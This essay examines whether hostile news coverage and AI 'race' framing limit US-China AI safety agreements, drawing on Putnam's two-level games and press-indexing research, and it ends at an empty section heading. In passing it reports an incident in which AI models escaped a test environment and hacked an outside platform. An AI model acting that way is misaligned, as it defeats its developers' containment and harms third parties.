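# Hostile press coverage and the feasibility of AI safety agreements

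## What is being negotiated, and what counts as hostile coverage

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). Three days later, the White House announced that the US and China had set up a government dialogue on AI and would open a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

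An AI safety agreement is any commitment between governments, from a joint declaration to a treaty with inspectors, meant to reduce dangers from advanced AI. While governments negotiate, their domestic news media often portray the other side as an enemy and a deal with it as a concession. The effect of this coverage on negotiations is disputed. The obvious guess is that it narrows the range of deals a government can sign. Sceptics reply that journalists mostly repeat what officials already think, and an older argument from bargaining theory is that an angry public can strengthen a government's negotiating position.

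### Four kinds of agreement

Trump refused one kind of agreement that week and accepted another, a communication line to Beijing. The line doesn't require anyone to stop building anything, so the two decisions conflict less than the headlines suggest.

The least demanding kind of agreement is a statement of shared principles. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed one in Seoul in 2024, declaring a common intent to steer AI towards good uses. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, class it as "coordination", meaning that the signatories acknowledge a shared view and each decides alone whether to act on it. The November 2024 understanding between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons probably belongs here too. Its subject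 is far graver, but it gives neither side a way to check the other.

An incident hotline requires a bit more. Each side has to staff it, and it is useful only if one side at some point admits to a rival that something has gone wrong. Such incidents are no longer hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source developers (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The September commitment is only to "establish a bilateral communication channel" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using it or what notice each side would owe the other. A line that nobody has to use would be easier to defend on television than a duty to report every escaped model within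 hours.

Governments can also agree on common tests. They can run safety evaluations together, or run the same ones and compare results, as the American and British AI Safety Institutes (state bodies that examine advanced models) have done. Between rivals this is difficult for reasons unrelated to the press. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon draws on secret government knowledge, which a partner could take. Some safety techniques also make models perform better, so helping a rival with safety can improve its models in other ways. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification methods and shared protocols is a safer area for cooperation. Rivals may also distrust the test results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats verifying that a model evaluation is authentic as a policy goal in its own right.

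The most demanding agreements set limits and verify compliance. The standard case in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) is a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, signed by the NATO countries and China. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing such limits. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand a visit to a site it suspects. Other proposed measures are tamper-proof cameras, registers of every advanced chip's location, and switches that disable chips. Inspection rights can go unused for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no one has ever conducted one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

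Hostile coverage probably matters more for more demanding proposals, though this is an inference. A declaration needs hardly anyone's consent, but putting foreign inspectors in a data centre requires the cooperation of a legislature, the security agencies and the company that owns the building. A newspaper campaign can influence any of them.

### The rival, the deal and the machine

Hostile coverage means news and commentary that presents the rival country as an enemy, or an agreement with it as weakness or betrayal. A story can attack either the rival or the agreement without attacking the other. An editor may loathe the Chinese government and still want a hotline to it, because hotlines are useful for communicating with enemies. The phrase "globalist scheme" attacks a type of agreement without mentioning a rival country. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)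 describes Trump as unusually warm towards Xi in the week of the agreement.

Race framing presents AI development as a contest between countries that one side must win. It both casts the other country as the opponent and makes any limit look like quitting the race. Trump's speech also used this framing, since in Kovac's summary it claimed that whoever masters the technology first wins.

Journalists can also be hostile to AI itself, and that coverage tends to help an agreement. People who are frightened of the technology see going without an agreement as worse, and will accept more to get one. Events in the autumn of 2026 offer some support for this. After the Hugging Face break-in and incidents at other companies, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly asked AI developers to slow down. The leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries then called for binding safety measures. But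 Roytburg also reports that the US and China, whose signatures would matter most, did not join that appeal.

Finke finds an older parallel in nuclear weapons. Many of the leaders who signed nuclear treaties believed that the risk of war without them was unacceptable, and President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. On Finke's reading, that belief is why states let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their facilities, which was an unprecedented degree of outside control at the time. This explanation rests on the beliefs of governments rather than those of newspaper readers.

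Alarm about AI does not always help a deal. Trump told the UN that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and gave this as a reason not to slow it down. Much depends on whether people fear what an AI system might do on its own, which gives both countries the same problem, or what the other country will do with it, which is another form of hostility to the rival.

### Framing, falsehood and fair criticism

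Unwelcome coverage is not always hostile, and hostile coverage can be accurate. Framing is the choice of which facts to include and what to set beside them. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), from China's state news agency, sets Trump's refusal beside a warning from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, about AI agents "going rogue", and beside the Brazilian president's call for rules. It omits the European-led appeal that China had declined to support. A reader could check every sentence, find no errors, and still conclude that, of the two powers, only the United States was holding out.

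False reporting differs from hostile framing because it can be corrected. If a newspaper reported that a treaty would let foreign inspectors copy an American company's models when the text forbade it, a correction could in principle undo the damage.

Some deals deserve hostile coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end chips, but might miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands to millions of advanced chips have no known owner. A columnist who complains that a rival could cheat on a training cap may therefore be making the same point as the people who study enforcement.

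A rough test is whether better terms would answer the objection. More inspections would answer the complaint that six a year are too few to catch a cheat, but they would not answer an objection to signing anything with Beijing. Many articles contain both complaints, so the test is better for classifying individual arguments than whole newspapers.

### Putnam's two tables

The usual framework for analyzing how such objections affect a negotiation comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam. His *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes a national leader negotiating at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and the other with domestic legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other.

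Putnam splits the process into a bargaining stage, which produces a tentative agreement, and a ratification stage, in which each side's constituents accept or reject it. He uses "ratification" broadly, to include both the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate and informal consent, such as that of a ministry or trade union whose help is necessary. Ratification does not require democracy, and the Japanese military, for example, had a say over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Constituents cannot amend the agreement without reopening the talks. A government's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that its constituents would ratify, and a deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

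Suppose two countries have agreed to cap the training of AI models and are negotiating how many times a year inspectors may visit each other's data centres. Country A worries about cheating, and its legislature will reject anything below 6 visits. Country B worries about spying and will accept at most 10. Both countries would therefore accept any number from 6 to 10. A change in press coverage could shift these limits.

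| Situation | A's minimum | B's maximum | Numbers both can ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Hostile coverage in A | 9 | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Harsher coverage in A | 11 | 10 | none |
| Hostile coverage in B only | 6 | 8 | 6 to 8 |
| Hostile coverage in both | 9 | 8 | none |
| Alarm about AI in both | 4 | 12 | 4 to 12 |

When newspapers in A persuade readers that B will cheat, A's minimum rises to 9. A deal is still possible, on terms that A's public likes better. If the minimum rises to 11, no deal is possible, even if both leaders would have signed at 8. Putnam describes the same sequence, in which a side gains by narrowing its win-set at first, then narrows it again and reaches deadlock. As the fifth row shows, a deal can survive a minimum of 9 in A or a maximum of 8 in B, but not both, so moderately hostile coverage in both countries can make the talks fail.

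The last row rests on another of Putnam's propositions, that the less constituents stand to lose from having no agreement, the smaller the win-set. Alarm about AI makes having no agreement look worse, which widens the win-set. Race framing narrows it, because anyone who expects to win the race can accept having no agreement.

Hostility to the agreement itself does not fit the table so well. Some constituents, whom Putnam calls isolationists, oppose international cooperation more or less whatever the terms. They do not move A's minimum from 6 to 9, because they vote no at every number. Since 34 senators can block a US treaty, that many isolationists in the Senate would make the whole column irrelevant. Publicity can bring more such people into the fight. Putnam observes that when an issue becomes politically charged, the groups that join are often those least worried about failure, which is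 one reason diplomats like secrecy. He also gives the example of Woodrow Wilson, who sought publicity by touring the United States in 1919 to rally the public behind the Versailles Treaty, but lost the fight over ratification.

Hostile coverage can also block an agreement after the leaders sign it. If they sign at 7 in the spring and hostile headlines over the summer raise A's minimum to 9, ratification fails. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, meaning that a leader breaks a promise because people at home will not let him keep it. B may find it hard to tell this from bad faith.

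The example is simplified. Real agreements have many terms, and A could trade visits for something else, such as the notice a state must give before withdrawing (Finke suggests four months). Leaders also have views of their own. Putnam first assumes that negotiators want only a deal their constituents will like, then drops the assumption because a leader who dislikes an agreement can block it even if constituents would support it. In *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, Milne (2011) used archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's model.

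Putnam acknowledges that his model also simplifies by having only the leaders connect the two tables. In practice, people at one country's domestic table talk directly to people at the other's. A track-two dialogue is an organised form of this, in which unofficial people from different countries, such as scientists or retired diplomats, discuss policy. If officials also attend in a private capacity, it is called "track 1.5". The International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants issue consensus statements, are an example. The two AI powers have much more unofficial contact than official contact. Bucknall and colleagues find that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country. People at a track-two meeting need nobody's ratification, so hostile coverage cannot shrink their win-set in the way it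 shrinks a government's, but they also have no power to promise inspections.

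## The view that hostile coverage narrows negotiators' room

Unlike participants in track-two meetings, officials can promise inspections, but they then have to defend the promise at home. Several scholars of the US-China relationship think that talk of an AI race has made such promises much harder to defend, and that the damage begins long before any vote.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that the race narrative, as well as an actual race, could lead to corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Ó hÉigeartaigh's later essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* addresses a more specific story, that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and that the winner will dominate the world permanently.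 He thinks the story is false, and dangerous because governments that believe it may make it true. "The world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction," he writes, as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes how politicians and companies use the AI race to argue against rules, turning policy choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". His argument does not depend on the race being a fiction. Treating the race as a matter of survival also makes each government wary of binding limits, in case they restrain it more than its rival.

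Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that the story of an AI race makes it "politically difficult to pursue cooperative initiatives without appearing to concede advantage". Xiao added in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), written ahead of a visit by Trump in May 2026, that treating China only as a rival may produce consensus in American politics but risks leaving less room for practical cooperation.

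Together, these arguments hold that coverage persuades voters and legislators that the rival is an opponent in a contest with one winner, and that this makes any concession more politically damaging. Negotiators, on this view, expect the damage, so they leave out the riskiest proposals and sign vague agreements. None of these writers tests the whole sequence. They also mostly write about a "narrative" that appears in company advertisements and government strategies as well as in the news. Who started that narrative is a separate dispute.

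### What legislators believe, and what a concession costs

The effect of coverage on beliefs is the easiest part to test in principle. Researchers can show different stories to randomly chosen groups and compare their opinions, or track opinion before and after coverage changes. These writers offer looser evidence about AI. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, say that officials in Washington keep asking them who is winning the race. Abiri finds the assumption of a race in both parties. At a Senate hearing in 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Legislators do hold the belief, but they could have got it from lobbyists, intelligence briefings or China's own 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, as well as from the news.

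*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could cheaply neutralise everyone else's defences. Anyone who believes this will think that a pause of a few months could lead to permanent defeat, and no number of inspections would make up for that risk. Some believers still want an agreement eventually. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed offering China a deal once it became clear that the United States would win, which would delay negotiations until the race was nearly over.

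Good evidence that such beliefs make concessions politically riskier would be cases of politicians who lost votes, money or office for dealing with the rival, or who backed a deal in private and opposed it in public. The nearest AI example is from the spring of 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

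These critics attacked the contact itself, before there were any terms to object to. But they were probably never going to support Sanders, and nothing suggests that their attacks hurt him. A senator from a swing state who cancelled a similar panel after such attacks would be better evidence for this view.

Candidates might also take campaign money into account. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC, a type of campaign fund that can spend without limit. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The clearest campaigns of this kind, though, have targeted domestic rules. When California considered SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on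 AI". If advertisers can present a state testing rule as helping China, it seems reasonable to infer that an agreement with China would be an easier target.

The case of Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, doesn't fit the theory well. Around the time of the Sanders panel, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading them, and by September they had agreed to a dialogue. The political risk of talking evidently did not deter the administration. However, talks carry less political risk than inspections, so the case is weak evidence of how risky a harder promise would have been.

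### Proposals that leave no record

The theory's central claim, that officials drop proposals because they expect hostile coverage, is also the hardest to observe. Suppose American officials considered offering China joint inspections of very large training runs but dropped the idea because they feared the headlines. There would be no draft sent to Beijing, no press attack and no Senate vote to study. The public record would look the same if the officials had never thought of the offer, or had rejected it because they feared spying or knew China would refuse.

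The better negotiators are at anticipating trouble from hostile coverage, the harder its effect is to observe. A competent negotiator who saw that such coverage had left no number of inspections acceptable to both countries would not open talks, and a perfectly cautious government would never suffer a revolt over an AI agreement. A history with no such revolts is therefore as consistent with a very strong press effect as with none, and counting the deals that collapsed because of press coverage will understate the effect.

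The reasons governments give in public don't settle whether hostile coverage narrows negotiators' room. According to Abiri, Washington rejects strict multilateral caps on advanced models on the grounds that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. That concern about cheating would apply even if press coverage were friendly. But an official who feared hostile headlines would be unlikely to say so. Beijing's motives are even harder to judge because, as Abiri notes, its internal deliberations are opaque, and scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of rules.

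Revisions are useful evidence when both versions are public. China published draft rules for generative AI in 2023 and the final text that July. Comparing the two shows that regulators removed a blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. Their motive still takes some inference, and Reuters attributed the softening to a wish to support the industry. Diplomats seldom publish their first drafts, so the useful evidence for talks between governments would be negotiating instructions, early texts, and interviews in which former officials name a proposal they dropped and explain why. Abiri and Xiao offer no such evidence for AI, and much of it may stay classified for decades.

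A partial substitute is to compare what experts recommend with what governments put on the agenda. Xiao suggested better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussions on safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. The September 2026 announcement included an incident channel. If joint testing never reaches an announcement, fear of hostile coverage may be a reason, but so may the secrecy problems that make joint testing difficult between rivals anyway.

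The vagueness of signed agreements is much better documented, since anyone can read them. Abiri points out that the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, is to meet again. The G7's Hiroshima Process asks for voluntary reports on the risks of advanced models. Abiri concludes that framing AI development as a race leaves concrete constraints "deferred, diluted, or displaced".

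It is less clear that the race frame is the cause. The G7 are allies, and Abiri attributes their caution to each country's reluctance to hold back its own AI industry, which governments can feel without hostile coverage. Bletchley was a first meeting of many governments about an unfamiliar technology, and texts written in those conditions tend to be vague regardless of press coverage. Stronger evidence would be a private draft with firmer terms than the published one, or two agreements on the same subject that the same governments negotiated, one under calm coverage and the other under hostile coverage.

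### How it reads in Beijing

Hostile words in one country can also affect its rival's politics directly, rather than through voters at home, because the rival's officials read them as evidence of intent. Xiao argues that the race story encourages policymakers to see even precautionary measures as offensive, and that this suspicion can reinforce itself. Xiao considers it especially dangerous with AI because a malfunction may be hard to tell from an attack. A government that expects the worst of its rival is more likely to mistake one for the other.

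The best-known example is from July 2025. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring the United States to be in a race for global dominance in AI. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the Plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. An official in Beijing who proposes limits has to explain why China should slow down when the United States has just announced that it won't. In Putnam's terms, a statement Washington wrote for its own public shrinks the set of deals Beijing can ratify.

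This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the view, but it is a single secondhand remark by an unnamed person. A Chinese delegate also has an obvious reason to tell an American visitor that American policy is the problem. The document in question was a White House strategy, which a foreign government has good reason to treat as a statement of intent. It has much less reason to treat a newspaper column that way. The anecdote supports the claim that official race language weakens safety advocates abroad, but it doesn't directly show that press coverage does the same.

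The official Chinese line didn't visibly harden that week, either. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke note in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay for The Wire China, that Premier Li Qiang announced an AI governance plan at the same conference that called for "global solidarity". Officials presumably drafted the plan before the American document came out, so this is weak evidence too. Speeches or policy papers in which Chinese officials cite American race language as a reason to drop a safety measure would be far more convincing, as would similar accounts from a dozen advocates.

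The effect of hostile coverage is also difficult to separate from the effect of government actions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list other obstacles to cooperation: export controls on advanced chips, the exclusion of Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes, and the addition of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the US Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations it names. Chinese officials judging whether the United States is hostile would probably look at these measures before American newspapers.

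### A race that begins because people believe in it

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about a self-fulfilling race starts from the claim that China is not now racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. He and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, that the leadership has not made it a national target, and that there is no sign of a crash programme. The main government initiative, AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose development paths China will explore.

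If Americans believe China is racing, even if it is not, they may cut safety rules and speed up. Chinese leaders who see this could then decide that they must race as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if the race story takes hold. The story would then be true, and a columnist who calls a treaty naive would have a better case. The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) also treat the accuracy of the race framing as less important than its power to become self-fulfilling and narrow political choices.

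This process does not require anyone to act foolishly. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country lock in its advantage indefinitely. The "fiction" he describes is that China is already racing for that advantage. But if such an advantage might be possible, a modest chance of permanent defeat would be enough for a Chinese planner to start hedging, even without certainty about American intentions.

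A weakness of this view is that the predicted race has been slow to develop. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in November 2017, yet in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They also doubt that the United States has consistently behaved like a country in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Perhaps race rhetoric leads to a race only if both sides act on it, and Washington has only partly done so. If Beijing does change course, the cause will be hard to identify, because American boasts about AI tend to coincide with American advances, which could alarm a rival on their own.

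Even a real race might not rule out agreements. Xiao points out that the United States and the Soviet Union set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements at the height of their rivalry. Xiao therefore recommends starting with small steps, such as technical exchanges on evaluating AI systems and joint exercises in responding when one fails, and thinks a sweeping framework may be unrealistic while trust is this low.

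## The view that the press follows governments and interests

Xiao and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a story that leaves officials less room to negotiate. Research on foreign news suggests that journalists get such stories mostly from officials. So a hostile newspaper may be a sign that people in government are already hostile, in which case the newspaper isn't stopping them from making a deal.

### Indexing

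The standard version of this idea comes from the political scientist Lance Bennett, whose 1990 paper *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* proposed that journalists "index" the news, meaning they tend to limit the views they report, in both news stories and editorials, to those that mainstream politicians and officials are voicing. Readers hear both sides of a treaty if senators are fighting over it, but if nobody with power objects, the objections mostly disappear from coverage, however many citizens share them.

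The press can follow governments without being ordered to, because reporters need a steady supply of material, officials provide it, and quoting elected people is easy to defend as democratic. When Bennett pressed the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw on why coverage of El Salvador had all but stopped, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress stopped talking about it.

To test the idea, Bennett studied how The New York Times covered US funding for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, between January 1983 and October 1986. Two coders read summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials and recorded who voiced an opinion on the policy and which way it leaned. Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from US officials and institutions and 139 from other Americans, including pollsters and interest groups. Over 17 periods, opposition on the paper's opinion pages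 rose and fell with the opposition in Congress that its news pages reported. The correlation was 0.63 or 0.76, depending on the measure, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The most telling period is the spring and summer of 1986, when the House voted for Reagan's request for military aid to the contras after repeatedly rejecting such aid. Before the vote, the White House had run a campaign of speeches and paid advertisements accusing vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Congressional opposition fell from 19 to 5 percent of the opinions in the news, and opposition on the opinion pages fell to the bottom of its range. Public opposition, which had averaged almost 60 percent in the Harris poll, had not collapsed.

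The vote on aid to the contras fits neither account neatly. Politicians changed their votes after opponents called them soft on an enemy, and the evidence on AI includes no such case. The Speaker of the House blamed the campaign for destroying the coalition against the aid. But the accusation came from the president, and the newspaper's opposition to the aid faded as opposition in Congress did.

One weakness of the study is that it used the newspaper itself to measure opinion in Congress. In *Government's Little Helper*, Zaller and Chiu (1999) fixed this by coding speeches and votes from the congressional record. They compared these with stories in Time and Newsweek across 42 foreign policy crises from 1945 to 1999. In the 35 crises up to the 1991 Gulf War, the correlation was again 0.63.

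The magazines tracked Congress more closely when the adversary was communist. In those cases, a ten-point rise in hawkishness in Congress went with a rise of about eight points in the magazines, compared with under two points for other adversaries. In 1994, 81 percent of congressional speeches opposed military action in Haiti, but both magazines favoured it. Zaller and Chiu suspect that Cold War reporters were afraid to contradict the authorities in a crisis, and that later reporters relied on a wider range of sources, such as aid workers and foreign diplomats.

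It isn't obvious which group a dispute with China belongs in. China has a communist government, and Republicans and Democrats largely agree about the AI race, much as opinion in Congress tended to be one-sided in the Cold War cases. But today's journalists don't work under Cold War conditions, so any prediction about AI based on the older pattern is a guess. *Unamerican Views*, which compares elite newspapers' coverage of the September 11 attacks in the US, Italy, France and Pakistan, also concludes that indexing does not apply outside America. In China the Communist Party directs the press, so the question of its independence from officials is different there.

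The direction of influence is hard to establish even in the American data. Members of Congress might be copying the press. Zaller and Chiu reasoned that, in that case, Congress should match the press most closely in roll-call votes, when cautious members have to declare themselves, and less closely in speeches, which bolder members volunteer. They found a slightly closer match in speeches, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Politicians and reporters might also react alike because they share a culture. Neither needed a cue from the other to be outraged when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

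### Cues, and when journalists stop following

In this account, voters rely on elite cues, which are signals from a politician or expert that people use to form an opinion on something they know little about. Few Americans study the terms of a treaty, even a nuclear treaty such as New START, but many know which politicians they trust. *The Relationships Between Mass Media, Public Opinion, and Foreign Policy* (Baum and Potter, 2008), a review of the research, describes a public that knows far less than its leaders about foreign affairs and makes up for it with such shortcuts. The shortcuts often serve people well enough, but they also mean that a voter's opinion of an AI agreement could depend more on which party's leaders endorse it than on the tone of any article.

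Baum and Potter argue that journalists do more than pass on what leaders say. They describe a market for information in which leaders are the suppliers, citizens are the customers and journalists trade between them. Early in a conflict the public is not very curious, so journalists have little reason to annoy the leaders who supply their information. Public demand rises when elites disagree, when events take people by surprise, or when leaders have stretched the facts too far to be believed. Journalists then have a commercial reason to investigate more closely, and the leaders' advantage shrinks.

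Most of the evidence behind this model concerns wars. Baum and Potter (2018), in *Media, Public Opinion, and Foreign Policy in the Age of Trump*, say that the same process works in trade negotiations, usually more slowly, so it is plausible that it would work in AI talks too. They also think the process has weakened. Partisan outlets and social media feeds let people avoid unwelcome information, so they tend to back their own side's leaders and distrust the other's. A president who signs an AI agreement might keep most of his supporters even if the press attacked it. The other party's voters would be harder to win over, and a treaty needs votes from some of that party's senators.

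### Where the American race story came from

If the press mostly passes on other people's messages, we would expect government officials, or people with business before the government, to have told the race story early and often. Transformer's history of the story fits that expectation.

In 2017, after China published its national AI plan, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" in an article that The Atlantic was paid to publish. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

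Others used the argument for different ends. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

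The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the story official backing. In its 2021 report, it called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. WIRED later traced the Biden administration's October 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission. In January 2025, Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior aides "came back to China".

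The Trump administration still treated AI as a race but defined winning differently. Many of Biden's advisers thought the winner would be whoever reached AGI first, so they tried to cut off China's supply of advanced chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar at the time, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", which is an argument for selling chips abroad. Companies also kept buying advertising space. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

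Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is part of this history because it funded think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. Some of the people who described AI as a race clearly believed it. A more serious gap is that the history covers what powerful people said and doesn't measure what newspapers printed. To show that the press followed, someone would have to count articles, as Bennett did, and find that race language appeared in ordinary reporting after officials used it. Reporters could also have read China's plan and concluded on their own that there was a race.

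Indexing can be tested. It predicts that coverage will contain plenty of argument about how to win the race, because Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about selling chips to China and so did the two administrations. It also predicts much less argument about whether there is a race, since few senior figures in either party have doubted that there is one.

If this account is right, persuading editors to drop the word "race" would change little so long as officials and companies kept using it. Advocates of an agreement would do better to try to persuade the White House, the Pentagon and the companies, and coverage would then change too. That advice is strongest when elites agree. But in 2026 the Hugging Face break-in came as a surprise, and Amodei's call for a slowdown divided elites. On Baum and Potter's model, journalists' own choices begin to matter under those conditions.

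### Obstacles that friendly coverage would not remove

People who doubt the power of the press can point to three difficulties that would remain even if all coverage were friendly. One is that rival governments have no agreed way to verify limits on AI, such as a cap on training. The US and the Soviet Union, by contrast, worked together on nuclear verification in projects such as the Joint Verification Experiment, and Bucknall and colleagues say this helped arms control. A legislator could vote against an AI cap because the other side might hide a data centre, without being influenced by hostile coverage.

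Another is the fear that the rival will gain more. Suppose a joint project on making models reliable would let American companies release products one month sooner and Chinese companies six months sooner. Both countries would benefit, but the American lead would shrink by five months. Scholars of international relations call this a problem of relative gains, and Bucknall and colleagues expect it to deter whichever country thinks it is ahead. They also mention the risk that a partner will plant a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure.

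Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and a safer Soviet arsenal was good for Americans. AI safety techniques that also improve a model's performance are harder to share with a rival.

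The last is the chip controls. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US policy on AI and China has blocked progress towards an international safety regime, because no guardrails can work globally without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. "Blocked" seems too strong, because after the sweeping controls began in October 2022, Biden and Xi still discussed AI at their 2023 summit, sent officials to a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November on human control of nuclear weapons. The argument is more convincing for a cap on computing power. China would be promising not to use chips that the US was already refusing to sell it, and the promise could lock in its disadvantage.

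On 21 September 2026, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Safety* that readers should expect little agreement on AI when Trump and Xi met. Within days the two governments had a dialogue and a plan for an incident channel. Neither requires inspectors, shared technology or any change to the chip controls. Such limited terms would be expected if the press follows governments and interests, but also if negotiators fear headlines, so they don't show which view is right.

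The obstacles are partly related to hostility. A government worries more about relative gains when it expects to fight the country that is gaining, and American officials justified the chip controls partly by citing the race. On this view, however, the hostility does not start with journalists.

### Whether the story can bind the people who told it

Those who think coverage constrains negotiators can accept this history and still object. Officials and companies have spent nine years telling voters that second place means defeat. If they now want an agreement, their opponents can quote those statements against them. An accusation that the White House had made up for its own purposes still led some House members to give way on the contras.

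The record so far suggests that the race story constrains leaders' language more than their policy. Sacks redefined winning rather than giving up the race, and Bessent's turn towards talks with China fits the same pattern. Baum and Potter's later work gives reason to expect this, since a president's supporters are largely unmoved by unflattering news about him. But they also warn that support can hold long after the facts have turned against a leader and then collapse suddenly, so a constraint might stay invisible for years before it appears.

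The two accounts predict different sequences of events after leaders change course. If journalists follow officials, hostile coverage should fade within weeks or months of a turn towards cooperation, and officials should not need to retreat. If officials are constrained by the hostile story they helped create, coverage should stay hostile after they have softened, and they should then weaken or abandon their proposals. A researcher could code newspapers month by month, as Bennett did, and use speeches and votes to measure official opinion separately. The study could start from the dialogue announced in September 2026.

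Timing alone could still mislead because, as Zaller and Chiu point out, presidents may pick the crises in which they expect Congress and the press to support them. When North Korea seized the USS Pueblo in 1968, President Johnson played down the seizure, perhaps because he doubted that Congress and the press would support him, so the episode never entered Zaller and Chiu's data. Similarly, if a president softened towards China only when he expected favourable coverage, the press would appear to be following him. Events that no government chose, such as an AI system breaking out of a laboratory, are a better test because officials have to respond before they know how the press will react.

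## The view that hostility at home can help a deal

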